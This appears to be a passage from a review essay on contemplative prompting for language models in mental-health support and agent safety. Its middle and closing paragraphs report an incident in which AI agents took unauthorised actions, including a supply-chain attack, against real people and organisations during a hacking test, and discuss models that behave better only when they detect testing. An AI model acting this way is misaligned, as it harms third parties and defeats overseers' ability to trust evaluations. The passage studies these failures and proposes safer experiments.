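*Toward Contemplative LLM* (Sprigler, Bogard and colleagues, 2026) describes software intended for studying contemplative prompts in mental health. Researchers can use it to combine any model with any set of test questions and any scoring method. It can already reproduce published results on how well models respond to people seeking help. But the part that would add contemplative prompts is unfinished, so there are no results yet on whether these prompts help.

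Tone matters more in this field than in most, because a cold reply can hurt someone who is already distressed. Contemplative language could still be a bad choice for some people. A woman with depersonalisation who writes that she no longer feels real might be frightened to read that there is no fundamental separation between self and other. A grader that rewards philosophical depth could give that answer a high mark. Sprigler and colleagues' software could help detect such cases, since it can score the same answer in several ways. Empathy and safety would need separate scores, and clinicians would need to check whether the answers suited the person.

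### How models behave as agents

All these experiments measured what models wrote or how they played a game. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is better evidence about conduct. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission during a routine test of hacking ability in July 2026. The testers had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters.

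In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an analysis of why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on.

Good moral judgement would not necessarily prevent such an attack, because a model, like Dung's professor of ethics, could give the right answer when asked and still act differently.

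This could happen for several reasons. An agent may overlook harm while busy with a task, even if it would recognise the harm when asked. It may consider the harm but give more weight to completing the task. Or it may not believe that the target is real. Contemplative prompts seem most likely to help in the first case because, under the mindfulness principle, a model is meant to keep checking its own plans for harmful steps. In the second case, better moral understanding would not help much, since the agent would already know the action was harmful.

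The incident did not test contemplative prompts, but it does show why safer answers to harmful requests are not enough. To refuse to write a fake medical brochure, a model has to recognise the harm in the request, whereas an agent has to notice harm in its own plans and change them. A more useful experiment would recreate the situation in a sealed environment, give agents a contemplative prompt, a plain safety warning of the same length, or neither, and count the attacks. Researchers could also ask each model separately whether such an attack would be harmful, and compare its answer with what it did.

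Such an experiment would also have to account for models that can detect when they are being tested. A model that attacked less often might be better behaved in general, or only during tests, just as people share more money when others are watching. To tell which, researchers would need to compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour in ordinary use.
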